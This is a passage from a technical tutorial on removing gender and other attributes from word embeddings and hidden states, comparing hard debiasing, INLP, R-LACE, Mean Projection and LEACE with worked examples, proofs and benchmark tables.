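The full Google News embedding has 3 million words and phrases, too many to check by hand, so the researchers trained a linear SVM on the smaller vocabulary and used it to label the rest. The SVM added 6,231 words, for a total of 6,449.

The classifier was right more than 99% of the time in cross-validation, but labeling every word neutral would have been right 99.2% of the time. The F-score is more useful because it counts both the gendered words that a classifier misses and the neutral words that it labels as gendered. It was 0.627, or about 1.2 such mistakes for every gendered word correctly identified. The result also depends on the training text. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the procedure, they got 2,141 gendered words for a corpus of news articles and 7,146 for Wikipedia.

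Hard debiasing leaves all the bias in a neutral word wrongly listed as gendered, and it removes part of the meaning of a gendered word missing from the list. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the published list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". Hard debiasing would therefore leave "wolf_cub" unchanged and remove the male component from "godfather".

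They also measured the damage in vectors trained on Wikipedia, using analogies whose two words differed by at least 0.5 along the gender direction. Debiasing should preserve appropriate analogies, such as "king" and "queen", and remove biased ones, but projection with the published list preserved only 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues blame the word list, because the same projection worked much better when they chose the words by a different rule. Their rule uses two directions, one from gendered pairs such as "man" and "woman" and one from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". It neutralises a word only if the word's component along the stereotype direction is larger than its component along the gender direction. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. The comparison probably favours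 the new rule, because it was built from biased analogies like those in the test, but the gap is large enough to show that the choice of words can matter as much as the choice of direction.

Dev and Phillips avoid the list by removing the direction from every word's vector, gendered or not. This is simpler, but the vectors for "he" and "she" become nearly identical, so the method doesn't suit applications that need to distinguish them.

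### What the tests found

To test hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". They scored each pair of words x and y by the cosine between x − y and she − he, considering only pairs whose vectors were fairly close together. Ten American crowd workers then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. Most of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs (19%) before debiasing, including "nurse" and "surgeon", and in 9 pairs (6%) afterward. The number of pairs they considered appropriate stayed about the same. In a separate example, debiasing changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" from "nurse" to "physician".

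This result is weaker evidence than it seems. If "she" and "he" are an equalised pair, their difference lies entirely along g. The difference between two neutralised words has no component along g, so any such pair scores zero. "Nurse" and "surgeon" therefore cannot appear in the new list, even if they are still strongly associated with women and men in other ways. A pair can appear only if at least one of its words is on the gendered list. This is true of all nine remaining stereotypes, including "hostess" and "bartender", "ballerina" and "dancer", and "maid" and "housekeeper".

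The edit had little effect on standard benchmarks, two of which test word similarity and one analogies:

| Benchmark | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG (similarity) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS (similarity) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| MSR (analogies) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

On the full 3-million-word embedding, hard debiasing again changed no score by more than 0.4 points. This is unsurprising, since neutralising removes only one of 300 dimensions.

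Indirect bias also seems to have fallen, though the evidence is only one example. Before the edit, the occupations closest to "softball" rather than "football" were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Afterwards, they were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". The second list is better, but it still includes "bookkeeper", which has no obvious connection with softball.

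Later tests gave mixed results. In Dev and Phillips' GloVe vectors, hard debiasing lowered the score on a word-similarity benchmark from 0.637 to 0.537, while projecting the direction out of every word lowered it only to 0.627. But the equalising formula in their paper differs from the original, so their version of hard debiasing may account for part of the loss. The WEAT score for careers and family fell from 1.623 to 1.221 with hard debiasing and to 1.233 when every word was projected, so about three quarters of the measured association remained either way.

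Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that hard debiasing slightly improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity but made the vectors worse at legitimate gender analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On a set of 506 such analogies, the best version of hard debiasing they tried raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1% in vectors trained on news, and from 8.7% to 18.8% in vectors trained on Wikipedia. A general benchmark can easily miss this damage because few of its questions involve gender.

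### When projection matches retraining

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removing a component from trained word vectors is, under certain conditions, equivalent to training on less biased text.

Their theorem relies on how word2vec and GloVe work. Both learn two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector, which represents the word when it appears near another one. Training pushes the dot product of one word's vector with another's context vector towards a measure of how often the two words occur together. For the usual version of word2vec, that measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus a constant:

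PMI(w, x) = log [ p(w, x) / (p(w) p(x)) ]

PMI is high when two words occur together more often than they would by chance, given their separate frequencies. Let M be the table of these values for all words and contexts. If the word vectors are the rows of W and the context vectors are the rows of C, then ideally M = WCᵀ.

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a word as unbiased with respect to "she" and "he" if its entries in M are the same for both. Suppose an engineer removes the component along she − he from a word vector, giving w′. The difference between the two entries is then

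w′ · (c_she − c_he) = λ w′ · (she − he) = 0

The first expression assumes the vectors reproduce M exactly, and the next step assumes every context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector (C = λW). The final step holds because w′ has no component along she − he. The projected vectors therefore match a table in which "she" and "he" are interchangeable for that word, as they would be in an unbiased corpus.

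The proof is sound, but real embeddings don't satisfy its assumptions very well. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions cannot exactly reproduce a PMI table with many thousands of rows and columns. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared word2vec vectors with those predicted from the PMI table and the context vectors. For the 10,000 most common words, the correlation was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8.

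The assumption that C = λW is also doubtful. *Analogies Explained* (2019) points out that setting C equal to W would require a PMI table with no negative eigenvalues, which typical corpora don't produce. Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that word2vec's context vectors point in nearly the opposite direction from its word vectors. The assumption is more plausible for GloVe, where the two sets of vectors are essentially noisy copies of each other.

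However, the theorem holds as long as c_she − c_he is parallel to she − he, even if C as a whole is not a multiple of W. Any offset that all context vectors share cancels out in the subtraction. Mimno and Thompson's result doesn't settle whether this weaker condition holds. Anyone who trains their own vectors can check by saving the context vectors, which word2vec users normally discard, and computing the cosine between the two differences.

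Hard debiasing usually violates two further conditions of the theorem. The theorem requires removing every direction spanned by the seed-pair differences, which could be up to ten directions for ten pairs, but hard debiasing normally removes only the first principal component. The theorem also requires vectors with their original lengths, but hard debiasing usually rescales them to length 1. This changes the direction of the difference between "she" and "he" if their original lengths were unequal.

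Even when all the conditions hold, "unbiased" has a narrow meaning. It covers only the chosen pairs, so a word that is unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman". Unbiased words can also keep stereotyped links to other neutral words. In the four-word example without rescaling, if C = W, the reconstructed entry in the context of "receptionist" is 0.691 for "nurse" and −0.077 for "engineer". The gap of 0.768 is 57% of the original gap. In a corpus with these statistics, "she" and "he" would be used alike, but "nurse" and "receptionist" would still appear in similar contexts.

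Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared projection with retraining. One of their methods swaps 124 pairs of gendered words in a copy of the corpus, adds the copy to the original and trains new vectors on both. The two words in each pair should then occur equally often with any given neutral word, which is close to the theorem's definition of an unbiased corpus. The retrained vectors made fewer errors on legitimate gender analogies than the original vectors did, whereas hard debiasing made many more. But in the news corpus, swapping words didn't reduce the association between male names and careers (d = 1.79, compared with 1.74 originally), because names were not on the swap list. Hard debiasing with a two-dimensional subspace reduced it to 1.15. Projection may therefore not give the same vectors as training on balanced text.

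### Soft debiasing and other partial edits

Soft debiasing looks for a single linear map T, applied to every word, that balances two goals. It should change the similarities between words as little as possible, and it should leave neutral words with small components in the bias subspace. Bolukbasi and colleagues choose the T that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here the columns of W are the vectors for all words, the columns of N are the vectors for neutral words, and the columns of B span the bias subspace. (The λ here is unrelated to the one in the theorem.) The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the total change in dot products between words, and the second is the bias that remains. A very large λ forces the neutral words' bias components to zero, as in hard debiasing. The researchers used λ = 0.2, then rescaled the vectors to length 1. Soft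 debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing.

The four-word example suggests one reason. Suppose that T can only multiply the gender coordinate by a factor s. The best choice is then

s² = A / (A + λ)

where A is the sum of the squared gender components, 1.18 in this case. With λ = 0.2, s is 0.92, and direct bias falls only from 0.54 to 0.51. The effect is likely to be even smaller in a large vocabulary, because the first term has an entry for every pair of words and the second only has one for each neutral word and bias direction. A value of λ that works for one vocabulary may therefore do almost nothing for a larger one.

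Another partial edit, from Dev and Phillips, keeps a fraction of each word's bias component that depends on the length of the rest of the word's vector. Three versions of this method had WEAT scores between 1.241 and 1.253, compared with 1.233 for full projection, and did slightly better than full projection on ordinary analogies.

Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, weights several directions by how much variance they explain:

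w′ = w − Σ aᵢ (gᵢ · w) gᵢ

The directions gᵢ are the first four principal components of the differences between 100 female and 100 male names, and aᵢ is the share of variance that gᵢ explains. Dawkins applied this method to the retrained 2018 version of GloVe, without its gender coordinate. Benchmark scores hardly changed, but the best classifier's accuracy at recovering gender fell only from 0.993 to 0.992.

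Such a small change is what one should expect from an edit that can be undone. If an edit multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix A, so that w′ = Aw, then any linear score u · w can be computed from the edited vectors:

u · w = (A⁻ᵀu) · w′

Multiplying the gender coordinate by 0.1 in the four-word example reduces direct bias from 0.54 to 0.065. A linear probe trained on the edited vectors can compensate by making its weight on that coordinate ten times as large. Dawkins's edit is also invertible, unless a single direction explains all the variance.

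Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this on hidden states from three language models. A conceptor is a matrix that describes the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and its complement shrinks those directions without deleting any. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether a model had been told to display a trait, such as sycophancy or humour, or its opposite. Averaged over seven traits and the three models, balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' accuracies) was 0.893 both before and after the edit.

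The filter barely changed the hidden states in this test, so the identical scores are weak evidence on their own. The algebra is stronger evidence, and it applies equally to gender and to these traits. In practice, though, if an edit severely shrinks a component, rounding errors or a penalty on large weights can prevent a probe from recovering it.

The effect of a partial edit therefore depends on how the vectors are used afterwards. A classifier trained before the edit, with its weights unchanged, will respond less to gender, but one trained on the edited vectors can learn to reverse the edit. Partial edits can still change how an application behaves. Dawkins's method reduced errors on a test of whether a model infers "he prepared a meal" from "a person prepared a meal", while completely removing the same four directions did not.

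An edit must delete at least one dimension, and the right one, to prevent a new linear probe from recovering an attribute. In Razdan and Balamurugan's experiment, deleting a random direction left the probe's balanced accuracy at 0.893, while deleting one direction chosen by LEACE, an eraser fitted to the labels, lowered it to 0.663.

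## Erasing a labelled attribute: nullspace projection and least-squares erasure

Seed pairs such as "he" and "she" suit single words, but sentences and hidden states rarely come in pairs, so newer methods learn from labelled examples. An engineer labels each vector with the attribute and fits an eraser, a function that edits the vectors so that a linear classifier can no longer learn to predict the label. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains one classifier after another and deletes the direction that each one uses, which often deletes far more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is simpler. Training a linear classifier only helps if the groups have different average vectors, so LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

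### Labels instead of seed pairs

A biography of a woman has no counterpart about a man with the same life story, so there is no matching embedding to subtract. But its pronouns usually reveal the person's gender, which can serve as a label. *Null It Out*, which introduced INLP, used 393,423 online biographies labelled with gender and profession. A label can be anything the engineer knows about each text. For example, *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) labelled documents by source or language to stop their embeddings from clustering by those attributes.

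Labels can also improve the edit for single words. *Null It Out* labelled 7,500 GloVe words as male and 7,500 as female, according to their components along he − she, and trained classifiers to find directions that predicted the labels. After ten of these directions were removed, a new linear classifier predicted the labels with 54.4% accuracy, close to chance. Removing the differences between Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten seed pairs lowered accuracy only to 80.7%. The learned directions had an advantage because they came from the same kind of labels that the test used. The labels also came from a single seed pair, so the test can't show whether the words lost stereotypes that he − she doesn't capture.

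### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear classifier for two groups has a weight vector w, and it scores a vector x by w · x plus a constant. The nullspace of w contains every vector at right angles to w. All of these vectors get the same score, so projecting the data onto the nullspace makes the classifier useless. Another classifier may still find a different direction that predicts the attribute, so INLP repeats the process:

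1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current vectors.
2. Test it on examples it did not see in training. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the largest group.
3. Otherwise, replace each vector x with x − (w · x) w / |w|².
4. Return to step 1 with the edited vectors.

With more than two groups, the classifier has a weight vector for each group, and step 3 deletes all the directions they span.

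*Null It Out* proves that each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones if the classifier starts from zero weights and trains by gradient descent on a convex loss. Later rounds therefore don't restore anything that earlier rounds deleted. A single round does limited damage, because the distance between two vectors shrinks by at most the difference between their components along the removed direction w. But the damage accumulates over rounds, and *Null It Out* used 35 rounds for words and 300 for biographies represented by BERT.

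The four-word example shows how INLP can delete too much. Suppose the original vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" are labelled female, and those for "engineer" and "captain" male. An SVM's boundary then depends only on the closest pair with opposite labels, "receptionist" and "captain", so the first round deletes the direction of their difference, (0.96, 1.2, 0). "Receptionist" and "captain" both become (0, 0, 0.64), but "nurse" becomes (0.054, −0.043, 0.48) and "engineer" becomes (−0.054, 0.043, 0.48), so the groups still have different averages. The second round deletes what remains of the first two coordinates. INLP has then removed two of the three dimensions, and "nurse" and "engineer" have the same vector.

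In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) identify this as a general weakness of INLP with an SVM. The words nearest the boundary determine the direction, and the many words further away don't affect it.

### Erasing with a single direction

R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trains a classifier and a projection against each other. The classifier's weights θ change to lower its loss, while the projection P, which deletes k directions, changes to raise it:

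min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ · P xₙ)

Here yₙ is the label of example n. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the best P hard to find. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, the Fantope, which includes all such averages. It alternates between small updates to the classifier and to the matrix, and moves the matrix back to the nearest point in the set whenever an update takes it outside. In the experiments, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

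On GloVe vectors, deleting one direction with R-LACE lowered an SVM's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to nearly 50%. INLP had not reached that level after 20 directions. This contradicts the suggestion in *Null It Out* that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions. Deleting up to ten principal components of the seed-pair differences made little difference to accuracy. (It is unclear why the effect was smaller than in *Null It Out*, which used the same ten pairs.)

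INLP needs many rounds even on its own training data, as a comment on the forum post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* points out, so overfitting can't be the whole reason. Ravfogel and colleagues give a better explanation, using linear regression. If the rows of X are the vectors and y holds the labels, the best regressor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and INLP deletes that direction. But to make the labels unpredictable, it would have to delete Xᵀy, the covariance between the vectors and the labels. The two directions usually differ, which is also why removing the LDA direction left a gap between the means in the earlier example.

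For two groups and centred data, Xᵀy points along the difference between the group means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' Mean Projection removes this direction, so it needs no classifier. In their test on GloVe word embeddings, one projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

With more than two groups, Mean Projection deletes several differences between group means. These differences are rarely orthogonal, so an engineer should orthogonalize them first or recompute the means after each projection. Otherwise, the second projection can restore part of what the first one deleted. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), a closely related method, avoids this problem by using the singular vectors of the covariance between embeddings and labels, because these singular vectors are already orthogonal.

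### Why equal means are enough

Vectors are linearly guarded if no predictor b + Wx beats a constant guess on any convex loss. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean. For the proof, let μ be the mean of all the vectors and μᵢ the mean of group i.

Suppose first that every group mean μᵢ equals the overall mean μ. For a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of their average (Jensen's inequality). The average prediction within each group is b + Wμ, so replacing every prediction in the group with b + Wμ cannot raise the group's average loss. This value is the same for every group, so it is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor.

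For the other direction, suppose that the vectors are guarded, and take two groups and the logistic loss. Let z be 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and let p be group 1's share of the data. The best constant guess gives everyone a probability of p. Since no linear predictor beats it, a small change in the weights can't lower the loss, so the gradient with respect to the weights must be zero:

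E[(p − z) x] = pμ − pμ₁ = p(μ − μ₁) = 0

This is true only if μ₁ = μ, in which case the other group's mean also equals μ. With more groups, the same calculation applies to each group.

The condition is also equivalent to zero covariance between the vectors and the label, because

Cov(x, z) = E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = pμ₁ − pμ = p(μ₁ − μ)

Mean Projection and full SAL therefore guarantee linear guardedness on the data used to fit them. INLP guarantees it only if it continues until the group means are equal, which its stopping rule doesn't check. Equal means also give every linear predictor the same average score in each group, but the share of each group that scores above a threshold can still differ.

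### Deriving LEACE

Suppose that an eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b. The covariance between the edited vectors and the label is P Cov(x, z), so the eraser guards the label exactly when P sends every difference μᵢ − μ to zero. This determines which directions disappear but leaves open where the edited points end up. LEACE chooses the P and b that minimise the mean squared change, E|r(x) − x|². It works in three steps:

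1. Whiten the vectors: subtract μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. Every direction then has a variance of 1, and directions at right angles are uncorrelated.
2. Delete the directions along which the whitened group means differ, using an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening: multiply by W⁻¹ and add μ back.

As a single formula, this is

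r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that step 2 deletes. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.

To see why this is the smallest possible edit, we can rotate the whitened axes so that only the first few coordinates covary with the label. Each original coordinate of x − μ is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and guarding the label means setting the weights on those first few to zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. It is therefore smallest when all the other weights stay the same, as they do in the three steps.

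For two groups the formula becomes simpler. Let d be the difference between the group means, and let n = Σ⁻¹d. Then

r(x) = x − [n · (x − μ) / (n · d)] d

The vector n points in the direction that LDA finds. LEACE moves each embedding along the difference of means, as Mean Projection does, but uses the LDA direction to set the distance.

In the four-word example, the means are (0.54, 0.62, 0.56) for the female words and (−0.54, −0.62, 0.56) for the male words, so d = (1.08, 1.24, 0). The vector n is proportional to (−1, 3, 0), and using (−1, 3, 0) itself gives n · d = 2.64. For "nurse", n · (x − μ) = 1.32, so LEACE subtracts half of d.

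| Word | Original | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0.024, −0.021, 0.48) | (0.06, 0.02, 0.48) |
| receptionist | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | (−0.024, 0.021, 0.64) | (−0.06, −0.02, 0.64) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (−0.024, 0.021, 0.48) | (−0.06, −0.02, 0.48) |
| captain | (−0.48, −0.6, 0.64) | (0.024, −0.021, 0.64) | (0.06, 0.02, 0.64) |

Mean Projection and LEACE both give the two groups the same mean, (0, 0, 0.56), whereas hard debiasing left the group means far apart on the second coordinate. Mean Projection moves "nurse" by 0.877 and "receptionist" by 0.768, while LEACE moves every word by 0.822. The mean squared change is 0.679 for Mean Projection and 0.676 for LEACE. LEACE's figure is the smallest possible here for any edit that makes the means equal, since they start 1.644 apart.

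Mean Projection is orthogonal, so it moves each point to the nearest place where the component along d is zero. LEACE is usually an oblique projection, but it can move points less because guarding the label only requires the group means to be equal. The component along d doesn't have to be zero for every point, so LEACE can keep any variation along d that other coordinates predict.

The advantage is larger in an example from *LEACE*. One group has the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other has (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The means differ only in the second coordinate, and setting it to zero gives a mean squared change of 2. But the first coordinate helps predict the second and contains no information about the group. LEACE therefore sets the second coordinate equal to the first, which also makes the means equal but gives a mean squared change of 1.

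The two methods give the same result, apart from a constant shift, when d lies along one of the principal components of the data. They differ little in the four-word example because d nearly does so there. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the special case that deleting a direction from a model's activations is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance.

Oblique projections can make vectors longer. In early experiments with LEACE on language models, the hidden states at some layers grew until the computation failed. *LEACE* solves this by mixing its matrix with just enough of the orthogonal projection that deletes the same directions to stop the total variance from increasing. The mixture still guards the label because both matrices send the differences between the means to zero.

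LEACE can also erase a numerical attribute, such as age, but the guarantee then covers only predictors that minimise squared error. If the labels are available whenever the eraser runs, an even simpler edit is to shift each group's vectors so that the group's mean equals the overall mean. Most applications don't have those labels, and for many, collecting them isn't allowed.

### Accuracy, new data and rescaling

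Linear guardedness limits a classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose nine women lie at 1 on a line and one at −9, while nine men lie at −1 and one at 9. Both groups have a mean of zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant on any convex loss. A threshold at zero still classifies 90% of them correctly. Similarly, a plane that separates "captain" from the other three words after LEACE gets three of the four labels right. The loss condition is therefore not always stricter than the accuracy condition in *Null It Out*.

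Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognise that outliers can cause this problem, and propose replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any plane through it leaves many examples on both sides. They prove that any linear classifier must make a minimum number of errors after the edit, but the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For two groups of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions, the minimum is only 25 errors. They also prove that in the worst case no single projection can do much better. Exact Tukey medians take too long to compute in so many dimensions, so they recommend Mean Projection in practice. Reporting a probe's accuracy as well as its loss is a sensible precaution.

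The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that after LEACE, a fully trained logistic probe gives every example in the fitting data the same score. Running a probe on those data therefore only checks the code, so testing the eraser requires separate examples. The sample must also be large enough. With 1,000 examples per group and 768 dimensions that each have a variance of 1, sampling error alone gives the measured difference of means a squared length of about 768 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.5, so a real difference of that size would be hard to locate.

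Any later change to the vectors can undo the edit. Rescaling the LEACE vectors in the table to length 1 enlarges "nurse" more than "receptionist", which moves the first coordinate of the female mean to 0.015 and that of the male mean to −0.015, so the means are no longer equal. Rescaling the vectors before fitting the eraser avoids this, as long as their lengths aren't changed again afterwards. Further training can cause a similar problem, because a model can learn to put the attribute into directions that a fixed eraser doesn't cover. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes this problem and refits the eraser every five passes through the training data.

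### Collateral damage

Removing more directions than necessary can destroy useful information. *LEACE* compared its method with INLP by erasing parts of speech from BERT's hidden states. With 18 categories, each round of INLP could delete 18 directions, and 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions. A linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories.

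Ravfogel and colleagues measured the cost for a task, predicting people's professions from BERT vectors of their biographies:

| Edit | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |

INLP's losses must depend on which directions it deletes as well as how many, because R-LACE deleted just as many with much smaller losses. The damage also depends on how strongly the vectors represent the task. When BERT had been trained further on the profession task, even 100 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

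Side effects of erasure can look like improvements. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between GloVe similarities and human ratings on the SimLex-999 benchmark rose from 0.373 to 0.489. *Null It Out* suggested that gender components might have been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by applying Mean Projection once and then deleting 34 random directions. The correlation averaged 0.478 over 500 runs, and 0.447 with random deletions alone, so most of the improvement was unrelated to gender. Mean Projection alone changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while INLP changed 43.

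A classifier's direction can include information other than the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when one set of coordinates predicts the attribute perfectly and the others contain only information about the task. An SVM maximises its margin, so it will also use the task coordinates if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary.

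For example, suppose that the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents profession. Two women lie at (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and two men at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The first coordinate is enough to tell them apart, and using it alone gives a margin of 1. But tilting the direction towards (2, 1) widens the margin to 1.118, so the SVM chooses (2, 1). Deleting that direction replaces the profession coordinate with

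0.8 × profession − 0.4 × gender

After the edit, a classifier that depended only on profession also depends on gender. The woman at (1, 0.5) and the man at (−3, 0.5) had the same profession score before, but now score 0 and 1.6. The difference of means here is (4, 0), so Mean Projection would remove gender and leave profession intact.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem by applying INLP to classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute. A good eraser should leave such a classifier almost unchanged. In one test, the task was to detect number words in a sentence and the attribute was the sentence's length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, and fell faster when the task label and the attribute were more strongly correlated. On three real datasets, accuracy fell below 60% in almost every case where the two were correlated.

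Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. When the task label agreed with the attribute, sentence length, in 80% of the sentences, the classifier relied more on length by the time its accuracy began to drop than it had before the edit. INLP's directions had mixed task and length information before they removed either.

These results are also a warning against using INLP to find out whether a model relies on an attribute. A fall in task accuracy after the edit doesn't show that the model used the attribute, because the edit may have damaged the task features directly. An engineer can repeat Kumar and colleagues' check by training a classifier only on examples that share one value of the attribute, applying the eraser, and seeing whether its predictions change. Another option comes from Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*,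 who measure the damage to a wanted property as

1 − (recoverability after the edit) / (recoverability before the edit)

Here, recoverability is how much a probe improves on a constant guess. A value near 0 means the edit removed the property, and a value near 1 means the property survived.

Mean Projection and LEACE don't train a probe, so they avoid the tilt caused by maximising the margin. But if women and men in the data tend to have different professions, the difference of means also contains information about profession. Any eraser that makes the means equal then has to remove some of that information, although SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE, preserves the embeddings' covariance with the task label.

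### Choosing a method

| Method | Directions deleted for two groups | Type of projection | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | One per round, often dozens | Orthogonal | Reproducing earlier studies |
| R-LACE | Chosen in advance, often one | Orthogonal | Optimising against a particular classifier loss |
| Mean Projection | One | Orthogonal | Small samples, or vectors that must not get longer |
| LEACE | One | Oblique | Most other cases with a linear classifier |

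LEACE is the best default because it combines the guarantee with the smallest edit. On BERT embeddings of biographies, it was about 100 times as fast as R-LACE and needed no tuning. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes Mean Projection as a heuristic that is simpler and takes less computation. For two groups, however, Mean Projection erases the label as completely as LEACE does, so the two methods differ in practice in how much else they change.

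With a small sample, Mean Projection may be the safer choice because it estimates only the group means. LEACE also needs a covariance matrix, which has 295,296 separate entries for vectors with 768 dimensions. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, n can fit the labels perfectly by chance and then move new vectors by almost arbitrary amounts. A common remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one. The guarantee on the fitting data still holds, because the two-group formula sends d to zero for any n that isn't at right angles to d. However, the edit is no longer exactly the smallest possible.

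The effect of LEACE also depends on the attribute being erased. *The Medium Is Not the Message* found that LEACE helped most when the unwanted attribute lay along the dominant directions of the embedding. Deleting principal components without using labels gave less consistent gains and did much more harm on a general benchmark. If the attribute has too many dimensions, LEACE erases the whole embedding. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second embedding as the attribute and finds a case where every direction of the first embedding has some covariance with it. LEACE then has to map every vector to zero, even though some of the covariances are small.

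All four methods assume that a linear classifier will use the edited vectors. LEACE makes the group means equal but can leave differences in variance, and *MANCE* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe can use these differences to recover the attribute.

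## Checking whether edited words still group by gender

After projection, a word such as "nurse" can still be close to words that used to lean female. Gonen and Goldberg measured how much of this grouping remains in hard-debiased word2vec vectors and in a version of GloVe trained to be gender-neutral. In both, most of the strongly gendered words were still easy to sort into their original groups. Removing one direction therefore leaves gender predictable. It is less clear whether the remaining groups reflect stereotypes, because words that lean the same way often share a topic.

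### The original tests

Training for GN-GloVe, the neutral version of GloVe, concentrates gender in the last coordinate and pushes the other coordinates of neutral words towards right angles with the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They also compared the hard-debiased Google News vectors with the same vectors before the edit.

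The test vocabulary for each embedding is its 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, minus any that contain capitals, digits or punctuation, any longer than 20 characters, and the gendered words that each method leaves alone. This leaves 26,189 words for word2vec and 47,698 for GloVe. Each word is labelled male or female by its component along he − she in the unedited vectors. The tests therefore measure how well the edited vectors predict a score calculated from the original ones.

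| Test | Word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The clustering test used the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words. K-means, an algorithm designed to keep each word close to its group's average, split them into two groups without using the gender labels. Accuracy is the share of words whose group matches their label, and random groups would score about 50%.

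For the classifier test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 2,500 most extreme words on each side. They trained an SVM on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000. The SVM used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved boundaries. A high score means that a classifier can use what it learns from some gendered words to classify others.

The neighbour test scores each word's bias as the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. The table shows how strongly this score correlates with the word's original gender component. Hard debiasing lowered the correlation only from 0.741 to 0.686 across the vocabulary, though the drop was larger for professions.

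GN-GloVe does better than hard debiasing on the clustering test but worse on the classifier test. The two methods started from different embeddings, so these results don't compare them fairly. The disagreement does suggest that the tests measure different things.

### Names, careers and families

Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests, which compared male and female first names with words for careers and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. They used names rather than words such as "girl" and "brother" because both methods already handle those words well. After hard debiasing, the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064.

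All six p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the names still separate the word lists. But p-values don't measure how much an edit changed an association. Wang and colleagues reported effect sizes for the same three comparisons on word2vec. Hard debiasing lowered the effect for careers and family only from 1.89 to 1.80, but it nearly halved the effect for science and the arts, from 1.57 to 0.83.

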